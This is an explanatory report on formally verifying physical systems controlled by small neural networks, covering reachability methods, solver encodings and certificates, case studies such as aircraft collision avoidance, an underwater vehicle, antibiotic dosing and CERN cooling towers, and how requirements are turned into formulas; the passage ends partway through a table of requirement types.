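# Verifying Real Systems Controlled by Neural Networks: The Use Cases Studied and What They Show

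## What it means to verify a system controlled by a neural network

A neural network controlled system is a machine or industrial process whose control commands come from a neural network. The network might set the steering angle of a car, the climb rate of an aircraft or the fan speed of a cooling tower. Formally verifying such a system means proving that, from every starting condition in a stated range, the machine never enters a state its designers have declared dangerous or, for some requirements, that it does reach a state they want. The proof is about a model made up of equations for the machine and the exact numbers inside the trained network. Research groups now build verification tools and compare them every year on shared problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of that comparison.

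### The control loop

Control engineers call the machine or process the plant. At regular intervals, sensors measure the plant's state: the handful of numbers that describe its condition at that moment, such as position, speed and heading. The network takes those numbers and computes a command. An actuator holds the command steady until the next measurement while the plant moves according to its own physics, and then the cycle repeats. The time between two runs of the network is the control period. Counting time in periods, the whole loop fits on one line:

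x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)), with u(t) = N(x(t))

Here x is the state, u the command, f the plant and N the network. When a differential equation describes the plant, f is the result of solving that equation over one period with u held constant, and a careful proof also has to cover the moments between measurements. The model also ignores the time the network takes to respond, a simplification that Chen (2022) states explicitly in *Functional Overapproximation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*.

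The network is a chain of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). Controllers are tiny by the standards of modern AI, often with a few hundred neurons in all.

When engineers use a neural network instead of a conventional controller, the reason is often speed. Model predictive control, a popular conventional method, solves an optimisation problem in every control period. It predicts how the plant would respond to a sequence of commands, searches for the best sequence that respects the plant's limits, applies the first command and then starts again. This works well, but the computation can be far too slow. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) describes a power tool that strikes up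 to 40 blows a second and needs a new motor torque every millisecond. The optimiser took 115.9 milliseconds on average on a desktop processor, so the researchers solved the problem 1.5 million times in advance and trained a network with five layers of 50 neurons to imitate the answers. The network took 0.24 milliseconds, about 490 times faster, and ran the wrench on a test bench from a small embedded chip. Its slowest run in the desktop timings took 1.64 milliseconds, which is longer than the control period, so assuming an instant response is not always harmless. *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025) reports a similar gain on a small balancing robot, where the network took under 300 microseconds on board and the optimiser took several hundred milliseconds on a desktop.

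Other networks have no optimiser to imitate and are trained by reinforcement learning instead. A training program tries out commands, usually in a simulator, scores the results, and adjusts the network towards higher scores. This needs little prior knowledge of the plant. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) credit reinforcement learning with widening the range of complex systems that engineers can control. They count actor-critic methods among the most suitable for control of the variants that learn without a model of the plant. These methods train an estimate of future reward alongside the controller. But the paper warns that they typically need a great deal of data and come "without any safety guarantees". A network that imitates an optimiser does not inherit the optimiser's guarantees either, because it only approximates the optimiser's answers.

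### What there is to prove

Requirements on these systems are either open-loop or closed-loop, which some papers call "static" and "temporal". An open-loop property concerns one evaluation of the network and requires the output to lie in a given range for given inputs. An example is "whenever the gap to the car ahead is below ten metres, the network commands braking". A closed-loop property concerns the network and plant together over time, as in "the car never hits the one ahead". *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, expresses both as formulas. An open-loop property holds if the output N(x) is in Y whenever the input x is in X, and a closed-loop property holds if the state x(t) is in the safe set at every time t.

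Proving the braking rule does not prove that the car never crashes, because the braking might be too weak or might start when the car is already going too fast to stop. Nor does breaking the rule always lead to a crash, since a network can give one odd command and correct it a tenth of a second later without causing harm. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug delivery system, states that tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that the loop stays safe over time.

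Testing is the obvious alternative to proof, and everyone in this field also does it. Benazet and colleagues simulated 35,000 runs of their wrench controller, and in 97.99% of them the network's output stayed within 2% of the optimiser's at every step. From this they could state, with 99% confidence, that at least 97.1% of runs drawn in the same way would do so. But in about 700 of the simulated runs the output differed by more than 2% at some step, and the guarantee does not cover starting conditions drawn in another way. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) point out in *OVERT* that testing can find failures but cannot prove that there are none, because a rare and catastrophic one may lie between the samples. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, therefore treat sampling to find failures and formally analysing which states a system can reach as separate groups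 of techniques.

Most formal analysis works with the reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in at a given time, from any allowed starting state. If the reachable set never includes a dangerous state, the system is safe. Computing this set exactly is infeasible for most nonlinear plants, so tools compute an over-approximation, which is a set with a simpler shape that contains the reachable set and may be larger. If the over-approximation includes no dangerous states, neither does the reachable set. A method that reasons this way is sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" when the modelled system is unsafe. Soundness is a property of the method, and a program that implements the method can still have bugs.

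If the over-approximation overlaps the unsafe region, the real system may be able to reach that region, or the overlap may contain only states that the system can never reach. A tool can then look for a counterexample, which is a concrete starting state and run that break the requirement, but a candidate taken from the over-approximation may be spurious, meaning that no real run matches it. The result can therefore be verified, falsified or unresolved. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that usually searches for a counterexample first, because finding one proves that the requirement fails. If it finds none, it computes a quick over-approximation. If that is inconclusive, it splits the input region into smaller and smaller pieces, computes bounds for each one, and returns "unknown" if it reaches the time limit.

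A method is complete if it always settles the question, given enough time. Complete methods exist for one run of a ReLU network, though the problem is NP-complete, so in practice the worst cases take too long to solve as networks grow. No complete method can exist for the closed loop over unlimited time, as Schilling and Zimmermann proved in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*. Their plant only copies the command into the state. Their network, with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, carries out one instruction of a two-counter machine, a primitive computer that can run any program. Deciding whether the loop ever reaches a certain state therefore requires deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in every case. This is one reason so many results in the field carry a time limit, such as "no collision within five seconds".

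### A loop worked by hand

A small example shows how verification can be inconclusive even when the loop is safe. The plant's state is a single number x, and the next state is x' = x + 0.5u, where u is the network's output. The network has two ReLU neurons, which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is the second minus the first, so u = −x for any x. The state starts anywhere in [1, 2] and must not exceed 3 during ten steps.

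Substituting u = −x gives x' = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. The reachable set shrinks from [1, 2] to [0.5, 1] and keeps shrinking toward 0, so the loop is safe.

The same calculation can be done with interval arithmetic, the over-approximation method that needs the least computation. It keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. With x in [1, 2], the command u lies in [−2, −1], so 0.5u lies in [−1, −0.5]. Adding the two lowest values and the two highest values puts x' in [0, 1.5]. The lower end comes from combining x = 1 with u = −2, which cannot occur because the network outputs −2 only when x is 2. Interval arithmetic allows this pair because it doesn't track how the command depends on the state. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simpler example of this dependency problem. For x in [0, 1], interval subtraction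 puts x − x in [−1, 1], although the answer is always 0.

One step of this does little damage, but the loop feeds the enlarged interval back in.

| Step | True reachable set | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.88] |
| 5 | [0.031, 0.063] | [−3.75, 3.84] |
| 10 | [0.001, 0.002] | [−28.8, 28.8] |

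The computed width grows by 50% at every step and reaches about 58 after ten steps, when the true width is about 0.001. The interval passes 3 at step five, and from then on the tool can only return "unresolved", even though one line of algebra shows that the system is safe.

Verification can fail on a stable system when the analysis uses only the range of the controller's output. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) shows this with an artificial example. Its plant has two state variables and settles to rest even without a controller, and the controller makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box around the rest point that the state can never leave. An analysis that uses only the output range finds no such box, of any size or proportions, because it has to allow for the worst command in the range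 at every moment. The paper describes this as treating the controller as an adversary. An analysis that keeps the controller's formula certifies every box whose first side is between half and two and a half times as long as its second. *ReachNN* (2019) had already raised the same objection to tools that pass the plant only an interval of possible controller outputs.

Keeping the formula also works best in the small example. On [1, 2], one neuron is always active and the other is always zero, so a tool that tracks expressions instead of ranges obtains exactly u = −x and therefore the true set. When a ReLU neuron's input interval has zero in its interior, the neuron's output bends within that interval, and the tool has to bound it with one straight line above and another below, leaving some slack between them.

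The other remedy is to split the set of starting states into pieces and verify each one. Ten pieces of width 0.1 are enough here, because each grows to a width of about 5.8 after ten steps, centred almost on zero, and so stays below 3. But the number of pieces needed grows quickly with more steps or more state variables. Twenty steps would take more than 550 pieces, and a plant with six state variables, each divided into ten, would have a million.

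### The families of method

**Set propagation** follows the loop as in the table above. The tool encloses the network's possible outputs, then the plant's possible next states, and repeats. Tools differ mainly in the shapes they use, from boxes and polyhedra to polynomials with an error band. The enclosure loses accuracy whenever the true set does not fit the shape, as when an upright box encloses a tilted square. These losses accumulate in a loop, which specialists call the wrapping effect. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2023) uses splitting to limit it. A tool can also treat several steps as one large expression instead of enclosing the result in a new shape after each step. This loses less accuracy, but the expression grows with every step, and *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) names scalability as the key challenge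 of this "symbolic" variant. All four tools in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues use set propagation.

**Solver encodings** turn the question into constraints and hand them to a general-purpose program. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that make a logical formula with arithmetic in it true. A mixed-integer solver looks for values that satisfy a list of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU neuron y = max(0, z), with z known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number h, becomes four inequalities and a switch a that is either 0 or 1:

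y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. To cover several time steps, the engineer encodes one copy of the network and plant per step and has the solver search for an allowed starting state that leads to a dangerous one. If none exists, the system is safe for that many steps. Sidrane and colleagues bring nonlinear plants into this form by replacing each nonlinear function, such as a sine or exponential, with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, which keeps the method sound. The difficulty is the number of switches, which can reach 5,000 for a ReLU network of 250 neurons unrolled over twenty steps. Li and colleagues, whose own verifier competes with these solvers, say the solvers scale poorly and make little use of graphics processors. Fink and colleagues, who have no competing tool, also rate optimisation methods as less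 scalable than set propagation for checking a network on its own.

**Certificates** are functions of the state that prove safety or stability without following the system through time. A barrier certificate B is zero or negative at every allowed start, positive at every dangerous state, and never goes from zero or negative to positive in a single step. For the loop worked by hand, B(x) = |x| − 2 is a barrier certificate. It is at most zero on the starting interval [1, 2] and positive in the dangerous region above 3, and it stays at most zero because if |x| is at most 2, then |0.5x| is at most 1. This proves the loop safe for all time, whereas the interval method failed at step five. A Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target, positive elsewhere, and smaller after every step, proves stability. Here V(x) = x² works because each step divides it by four.

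A certificate thus reduces a closed-loop question to a condition on one step, which a network verifier can often check. *Vancomycert* describes a method called VerSAILLE, which starts from a set of commands that a theorem prover has already shown to be safe and derives from it an open-loop requirement on the network. Any network that meets this requirement inherits the safety guarantee for unlimited time. Certificates are hard to find. Engineers often train a second neural network to serve as the certificate, and the more flexible that network is, the harder it is to prove that it satisfies the conditions.

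**Exhaustive enumeration on a grid** divides the whole range of states into finitely many cells. For each cell, a tool bounds the commands the network can give and works out which cells the plant can move to next. It then searches this finite map for a path from a starting cell to a dangerous one. This works well on the small loop. With cells of width 0.5, even crude interval arithmetic shows that the five cells covering [−0.5, 2] lead only to one another, so the state never leaves them. Errors don't accumulate because each step starts again from a small cell. But the number of cells multiplies with every state variable, and 100 cells along each of six variables makes a trillion. Model checkers, which are general-purpose programs for exploring every state of a finite model, have a similar problem. Fink and colleagues found, from the literature and their own experience, that model checkers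 are unsuitable for deep networks or networks with many inputs, because the network's parameters increase the number of states and reasoning about floating-point arithmetic takes a lot of computation.

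## Choosing an application and knowing how real it is

Published case studies range from a physical car to a few equations that resemble one, and the word "verified" appears in the titles of both kinds. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Did the engineers build the network for a real machine or process?
2. Did they fit the plant model to measurements of it?
3. Did the network they verified run on the hardware?
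4. Does anyone use it in daily operation today?

The value of a proof depends on how closely its equations match the machine. Fitting the model to measurements gives an estimate of the mismatch. Running the network on the hardware can reveal effects missing from the model, such as a sensor that returns bad readings.

### The applications by sector

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that compute which way an unmanned aircraft should turn to avoid another aircraft. Guidotti (2022) observed in *Verification of Neural Networks for Safety and Security-critical Domains* that researchers had produced many verification methods but very few general benchmarks, and that ACAS Xu, released in 2017, was still the most popular benchmark. Another aviation example is a controller that uses a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline.

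Work on road vehicles is the most varied. It includes a small racing car steered by lidar (a laser range sensor), emergency braking based on camera images, adaptive cruise control, and a toy-sized robot car that follows a track. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) studies straight-line highway driving, a problem posed as a shared challenge for formal-methods researchers. The paper uses a theorem prover for systems that combine programs with differential equations. Its proof holds for unlimited time and any choice of parameters, even when reaction time and braking power vary within bounds during the drive.

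Underwater vehicles, cooling towers, chemical plants and drug dosing have each been studied at least once, and spacecraft docking is among the shared competition benchmarks. In *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2025) assembled eight simulation models, including energy systems such as a steam condenser and a wind turbine, each with a conventional controller and one trained by reinforcement learning. They tested both controllers by falsification, an automated search for inputs that make the simulation violate its requirement. The table omits these systems because falsification doesn't prove that a system meets its requirement.

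| Application | Sensor or inputs | Network | Plant states | Property | Real plant? | Model fitted to measurements? | Ran on hardware? | In service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Position, heading and speeds of two aircraft | 45 networks of 300 neurons | 5 | Open-loop, later closed-loop | Early prototype for a real system | No | None reported | No |
| Racing car | Lidar | Two layers of 64 or 128 neurons | 4 | Closed-loop | Yes, a small-scale car | Yes | Yes | No |
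| Aircraft taxiing | Camera | Small image network | 2 | Closed-loop | Simulated | No | No | No |
| Emergency braking | Camera | Image network | 2 | Closed-loop | Simulated | No | No | No |
| Underwater vehicle | Sonar, replaced by a network | 184 neurons in three networks | 8 | Closed-loop | Simulated | To simulator data | No | No |
| Cruise control | Speed, relative speed, gap | 30 to 90 neurons | No plant model | Open-loop | Imitates a production-type function | No plant model | No | No |
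| Robot car on a toy track | Camera | 234,136 parameters | No plant model | Open-loop | Yes | No plant model | Unclear | No |
| CERN cooling towers | Three temperatures | 32 neurons | No plant model | Open-loop | Yes | No plant model | Not deployed | No |
| Antibiotic dosing | Drug level, temperature, white cells, age, weight | 192 neurons | 1 in the proof | Closed-loop, unlimited time | Simulated patients | No | No | No |

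### Networks without a machine

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set and slows the car when the vehicle ahead gets too close. In *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues trained networks to imitate a cruise-control function similar to those in production cars, then checked them with NeVer2, their own training and verification tool. They had no simulator, so they treated the function as a black box. They drew a million random combinations of the car's speed (0 to 50 metres per second), the relative speed of the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the gap (0 to 150 metres), and recorded the acceleration the function returned for each.

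This is an easy way to get data, but it fills the data set with situations that don't occur on real roads. With these ranges, the car ahead is driving backwards in about a quarter of the samples. The verification covered the same ranges, so a network could fail verification because of how it behaves behind a car reversing at 100 kilometres an hour.

The researchers checked three open-loop properties. The acceleration must stay between −3 and 1 metres per second squared, the network must not accelerate when the gap is shorter than the safe distance, and it must not brake when the gap is longer. The published results use a minimum headway (the time gap to the car ahead) of 1.5 seconds and an extra margin of 5 metres. All three networks passed the first check and failed the other two. The two failures are not surprising, because an imitation is unlikely to switch between braking and accelerating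 at exactly the right distance.

The researchers then relaxed the two distance rules so that neither applied within 20 metres of the boundary. The 30-neuron network now passed the rule against needless braking, and the 70-neuron network passed the rule against accelerating when too close. The other four checks still failed. Every check took less than a minute. For the 70-neuron network, only the slowest setting, which computes the network's exact output set, could prove the property. The faster settings returned "False", which for these settings means only that they found no proof.

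The requirement itself is also stated inconsistently. Demarchi and colleagues define the minimum safe distance as the headway multiplied by the car's own speed, but their printed formulas for the two distance rules use the relative speed. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second behind another at the same speed, the required gap, including the margin, is 50 metres under the definition and 5 metres under the printed formula. This may be a misprint, but if the tool checked the formula as printed, passing is little evidence that the car follows at a safe distance. A few simulator runs would probably have revealed the mistake.

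Chemical plants often already have a controller that the operators trust, so a neural network can be compared with that controller when a requirement is hard to write. *Verification of Neural-Network-Based Explicit Control Systems Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), presented at a chemical engineering conference, encodes a ReLU network as mixed-integer constraints and poses two optimisation problems. The first finds the largest deviation of the network N from the original controller K, which is the maximum of |N(x) − K(x)| over all states x in the operating range. The second finds the most extreme values that the plant's states can reach with the network in control, such as the highest temperature.

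The deviation is useful when engineers know how large a command error the original loop can tolerate. If the network's largest deviation is smaller than that, the loop stays safe with the network too. But the published abstract doesn't name a plant, so readers can't use it to answer the four questions.

Some verified networks come from industry but do not control anything. *Anomaly Recognition with Trustworthy Neural Networks*, by Guidotti, Pandolfo and Pulina, uses data from an elevator simulation that Siemens developed. The simulated faults were a degraded pulley, sliding and damaged bearings, and engineers at WEG condensed each journey into 187 numbers. One network identifies the fault, and another estimates how far the elevator's behaviour is from normal. Neither sends commands to the elevator, so there is no control loop, and the study is a borderline case for this report.

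The researchers could check local robustness, meaning that a network's answer stays nearly the same when its inputs change slightly. They scaled every input to between 0 and 1. All three sizes of the fault-naming network passed when each input could change by up to 0.001, two passed at 0.01, and none passed at 0.1. The severity networks failed at every level. Guidotti and colleagues describe those failures as counterexamples, but they used an over-approximating algorithm, so it is safer to treat the failures as unresolved.

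### Where the plant model comes from

A closed-loop proof needs a plant model, and simplifying that model enough to analyse it can make it very different from the real machine. In *Case Study*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues examined an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and must steer around an obstacle. In their simulator, sonar supplies the distance to the obstacle and the closest point of approach, which is how near the vehicle will pass if it holds its course. A network with two layers of 32 neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, maps these two inputs to four outputs. A nonlinear function converts the outputs into a heading change and a speed, and a conventional controller uses these to compute the actuator commands.

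The researchers found this chain intractable to verify, so they kept the controller network and replaced everything around it. A second network, with seven layers of ten neurons, stands in for the sonar. A third, with 50 neurons, stands in for the nonlinear function. A linear model with eight state variables replaces both the vehicle and its conventional controller:

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t)

They recorded a series of manoeuvres in the simulator and chose the matrices A and B to reproduce them, a procedure called system identification. The resulting model predicts motion well enough, but its eight variables have no direct physical meaning.

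The researchers used star sets to follow the loop. A star set has a centre c, some direction vectors v₁ to vₘ, and a list of linear inequalities. It contains every point c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ whose coefficients a₁ to aₘ satisfy the inequalities. The weighted sums in a network layer change only the centre and the vectors, which takes little computation. When a ReLU neuron's input could be negative or positive, the tool splits the star in two, sets the neuron's output to zero in the negative part, and leaves the positive part unchanged.

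Cutting star sets gives the exact output of a ReLU network, but each cut can double the number of stars. The researchers therefore drew a single box around all possible vehicle states after each one-second step. The sets for the networks are exact, but the set for the whole loop is an over-approximation.

The vehicle had to stay more than 2 metres from the centre of a box-shaped obstacle 1 metre wide. In three scenarios the tool proved that it did, and the vehicle cleared the obstacle after 24, 30 and 29 seconds. In another, the vehicle started 17 metres away, heading towards the obstacle. The computed set touched the forbidden zone at the eleventh step, which left the result unresolved.

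Each of these proofs covers practically one run, because the starting states extend only 0.0001 either side of a single value in each variable. The linear model's position also differed from the simulator's by about 0.6 metres on average in a validation run. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues consider this small for a vehicle 2 metres long that travels at 1.5 metres per second, but it is nearly a third of the required 2-metre distance, and the requirement includes no allowance for it. The error hardly matters in the scenario where the vehicle stays 12 metres away, but it could in a closer pass. Because the model was compared with a simulator, even a perfect fit would not have shown that it matches a real vehicle in the sea.

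*Vancomycert* obtains a much stronger proof from a much simpler plant. Vancomycin is an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations and fail to cure the patient at low ones. The network sets a dose every 12 hours. The model treats the body as a single volume V that absorbs the drug at rate kₐ and eliminates it at rate kₑ. A dose D then adds this concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D·kₐ / (V·(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt))

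The peak of this curve is proportional to the dose, so it equals g·D for some constant g that depends on the patient. If the concentration is c when the network chooses a dose N(c), the patient stays below the safe limit L as long as

c + g·N(c) ≤ L

If the interval between doses is long enough, all earlier doses are past their peaks by the time of the next one. Their combined contribution can only fall from then on, and the same argument applies to every dose that follows. The researchers checked this reasoning in Rocq, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The inequality involves only one run of the network and is linear in its output, so they could check it with Marabou, a solver for ReLU networks.

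The proof covers unlimited time, but it uses a simplified model of the patient. The training data came from 50 simulated patients. The model assumes that patients swallow the drug, whereas hospitals infuse vancomycin for severe infections because the gut absorbs very little of it. In the simulation V varies with age and weight, but the proof fixes it for each patient because otherwise the inequality would not be linear. The proof also covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no antibiotic would pass. The researchers did not evaluate how well their network treats an infection.

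### From proof to hardware to service

Neural networks have controlled insulin doses for real patients, apparently without proofs of this kind. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review, describes a trial in which six adults with type 1 diabetes spent a week on a system called AIDANET. Its network imitates a predictive controller and needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the earlier version. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original controller's. *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* reports a trial in which patients spent 86.1% of the time in the target glucose range with a network and 87.5% with the predictive controller. The network needed a sixth of the computation. Both networks were evaluated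 with clinical and statistical evidence, much as the impact wrench was evaluated on a test bench.

Another option is to leave the network unverified and verify the software that limits it. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach in an insulin system that seven people used. Every five minutes, a network predicts what the body will need and proposes an insulin rate. A simple conventional controller computes its own rate from current measurements alone. The software compares the two over the past three hours and reduces the network's rate if its total would exceed the controller's by more than three hours' worth of background insulin, the amount a person needs even without eating.

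The limit is based on the observation that all correct dosing methods deliver about the same total over a long enough period and differ mainly in timing. The researchers formally verified key functions in the dosing software, one of which takes 25 lines of code, compared with 1,192 for its equivalent in a widely used open-source system. Because the researchers allow for a faulty or even malicious network, users can replace the network without a new proof. However, this approach gives a weaker guarantee about the patient. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction can still cause low glucose, though the limit reduces the possible harm.

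CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a real plant and its own verification staff, but it had not put its network into service either. *Model Predictive Control of Induced Draft Cooling Towers*, by Ghawash, Hovd and Schofield, presents a predictive controller for the towers that supply CERN's cooling water. Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues (2023) then verified properties of a small network meant to imitate that controller in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*. They described the network as a preliminary version, and slides by Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023), titled *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS*, mark it "NOT DEPLOYED YET".

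Adoption is slow partly because of standards. Fink and colleagues note that the process industry's functional safety standard, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, which protect a plant when something goes wrong. In aviation, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)* (2023), a joint report by the European regulator EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace, concluded that formal tools needed further development before they could handle machine learning at scale. The first machine-learning component that Collins took to the US regulator, described in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, calculates the best cruising altitude, a more modest task than steering an aircraft away from a collision.

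As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a formally verified neural network controller in routine service. Such a controller may be in use but unreported, since companies have little reason to publish details of their control software.

### What makes a good test, and how that biases the record

A good application for a first verification study has few inputs, which keeps the number of cases manageable, and known dynamics, so that a proof about the model has some relevance to the plant. An engineer can express its hazard as a number, such as a distance or a drug concentration. Its owner can supply the requirement and notice when the formal version is wrong. For example, CERN's engineers know that the fan should run at 60% to 100% of full speed in one operating mode, and a solver can check this requirement directly.

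The toy-sized robot car lacks the first and third of these. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) trained a network to find the centre of a Lego road in a camera image. To make verification easier, they reduced the images from 224 × 224 pixels in colour to 112 × 112 in grey, which still left 12,544 inputs. Nobody can specify which of all possible images show a road, or where the road's centre is in each one. The researchers therefore checked only that the network's answer stays stable when the pixels of a given image change slightly.

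Even this mostly failed. Of the verifiers Bukhari and colleagues tried, two did not support the network's operations, one stopped with an error, one returned "unknown", and one would have needed modification for this kind of output. Another tool did compute bounds. When each pixel could change by 0.001 on a normalised scale, the bounds put the horizontal position of the road's centre between pixels 9 and 107 of 112. At 0.01 they covered the whole image. Bukhari and colleagues conclude that requirements covering a whole region of inputs are hard to specify for all but the simplest problems with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

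Researchers consider the limits of verification tools when choosing an application. Guidotti proposed drone control as a source of new benchmarks partly because its networks are usually small enough for existing tools. For a car's electronic rear-view mirror, he found that the preferred object-detection network had 109 convolutional layers, while the networks in the 2021 verification competition had 11. Tools have improved since then. Fink and colleagues say the best can prove properties of networks with up to tens of thousands of ReLU neurons, but this applies to a network on its own, without the plant (the system it controls).

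Verification succeeds more often in published studies than it would on systems chosen without verification in mind. Researchers choose systems that suit the tools and often simplify them further, as with the underwater vehicle's dynamics and the robot car's images. Projects that fail early may never lead to a paper. An engineer who wants to know whether verification would work on a particular machine will therefore learn little from counting successes. It is more useful to find the case with the most similar sensor, number of plant states and range of starting conditions, and to see how much its researchers had to replace before the tool produced a result.

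## Stating the requirement and modelling the plant

Besides the network, a closed-loop proof needs a requirement and a plant model. People write both, and a verification tool cannot detect errors in either.

### From a hazard to a formula

Fink and colleagues describe a procedure with three roles, which they take from recent safety standards. A functional safety engineer analyses the risks and states the hazard in words. A control engineer turns that statement into bounds on the plant, such as a maximum temperature. A formal-methods expert then encodes the bounds as a formula that a tool can read. If verification fails or the formula turns out to be imprecise, the group revises the earlier steps, often several times. Misunderstandings are common because control engineers think in terms of convergence and stability, and formal-methods experts in terms of logic.

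Some meaning is lost at each handover. Suppose the hazard is that cooling water gets hot enough to damage the equipment, and the control engineer writes "at most 60 °C". The formal-methods expert receives only that number and isn't told where in the circuit the limit applies, whether there is a sensor at that point, or how long the equipment could survive at 61 °C.

The next step, translating the sentence into a formula, is difficult because one sentence can have several plausible translations that are not equivalent, as *LTLGuard* (2026) found when it used small language models to write the formulas. *ReasonSTL* (2026) gives the example of a rule that applies "if the current surges past 75 amperes". Language models often translate this as the moment when the current crosses 75, although the intended condition was any current above 75. If the current starts at 80 and stays there, it never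 crosses 75, so the mistranslated rule never applies. According to *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), language models do well on sentences with a clear trigger, response and time span, but keep failing on some short sentences about permission or exclusion.

Having people read the formula is not a reliable check either. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people whether sets of formulas would keep an agent in a simple game safe and let it finish its task. They were right 45% of the time on average, and were less accurate on the faulty sets because they tended to approve what they were shown. It is probably safer to write down a few example runs, agree on which are acceptable, and evaluate the formula on each.

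The last step is to translate the formula into the tool's input file. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) describe an "embedding gap" between physical quantities and the numbers a network receives. Engineers usually rescale a network's inputs, so 55 °C might become 0.55, and someone has to convert every bound the same way. A yes/no switch becomes 0 or 1, but the usual encoding allows every value in between, so a tool can return a counterexample in which the switch is at 0.97.

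The standard file format for these questions, VNN-LIB, is another source of mistakes because it can only express queries about whether an input with certain properties exists. To prove that the fan always runs fast enough, the engineer has to search for an input that makes it run too slowly, and the requirement holds if none exists. When the requirement is that something must be possible, the result is read the opposite way. To check that a cooling-tower fan can reach a certain speed range, Fink and colleagues have the tool try to prove that it never does. If the tool succeeds, the requirement has failed.

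Published benchmarks also contain errors. In VerticalCAS, a competition benchmark described by Sasaki and colleagues, networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. The description gives the advised rates in feet per second, including a climb of 1,500 feet per second, which is faster than sound. The intended unit is almost certainly feet per minute. A tool that used the printed unit would never register the advised rate as reached, so it would keep the simulated aircraft accelerating.

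### One sentence as two properties

The requirement "the temperature must never exceed 60 °C" can become an open-loop or a closed-loop property. For a simple illustration, suppose that a tank of water warms by 2 °C a minute and that a fan at full speed removes 3 °C a minute. Once a minute, a network N reads the temperature T and sets the fan speed u between 0 and 1:

T(t+1) = T(t) + 2 − 3u(t), with u(t) = N(T(t))

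The sentence is about the water, but an open-loop property can only restrict the network's commands. Someone therefore has to choose a rule that ought to keep the water cool enough:

**Open-loop:** for every T from 55 to 60, N(T) ≥ 0.9.

**Closed-loop:** for every T(0) from 20 to 50 and every t from 0 to 60 minutes, T(t) ≤ 60.

The open-loop rule leaves out the plant, but it happens to be enough for this tank. Water below 55 °C can warm to at most 57 °C in one minute, and from 55 °C upwards it cools by at least 0.7 °C a minute, so it never gets hotter than 57 °C. This argument turns a check of the network alone into a proof that holds for unlimited time, much as the antibiotic study did.

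But the argument depends on the plant's parameters. If the water warms by 4 °C a minute on a hot day, it gains at least 1 °C a minute even with the fan at full speed, and it passes 60 °C even though the network satisfies the rule. A delay can have the same effect. If the fan takes three minutes to respond, water at 54.9 °C with the fan off will reach 60.9 °C whatever the network does next. Fink and colleagues list feedback effects and delayed consequences among the reasons engineers cannot always reduce a closed-loop property to an open-loop one.

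The closed-loop version accounts for hot days and delays if the plant model includes them. It leaves out starting temperatures above 50 °C, everything after the first hour, and errors in the temperature sensor. A network that always runs the fan at full speed would also satisfy it, even though the water would cool by 1 °C a minute until it froze. Preventing that takes a separate functional requirement, such as keeping the temperature around 30 °C.

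### Five types of requirement

Most requirements in the case studies belong to one of five types. In the table, H is the time limit. The robot, vehicle and pendulum are benchmarks from the 2026 competition, and the fan and steering examples are illustrations.

| Type | Formula | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a set U | x(t) is outside U for all t up to H | A robot does not touch an obstacle for 6 seconds | The robot never moves |
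| Reach a set G by a deadline | x(t) is in G for some t up to H | A wheeled vehicle arrives in a small target region within 10 seconds | The vehicle leaves again |
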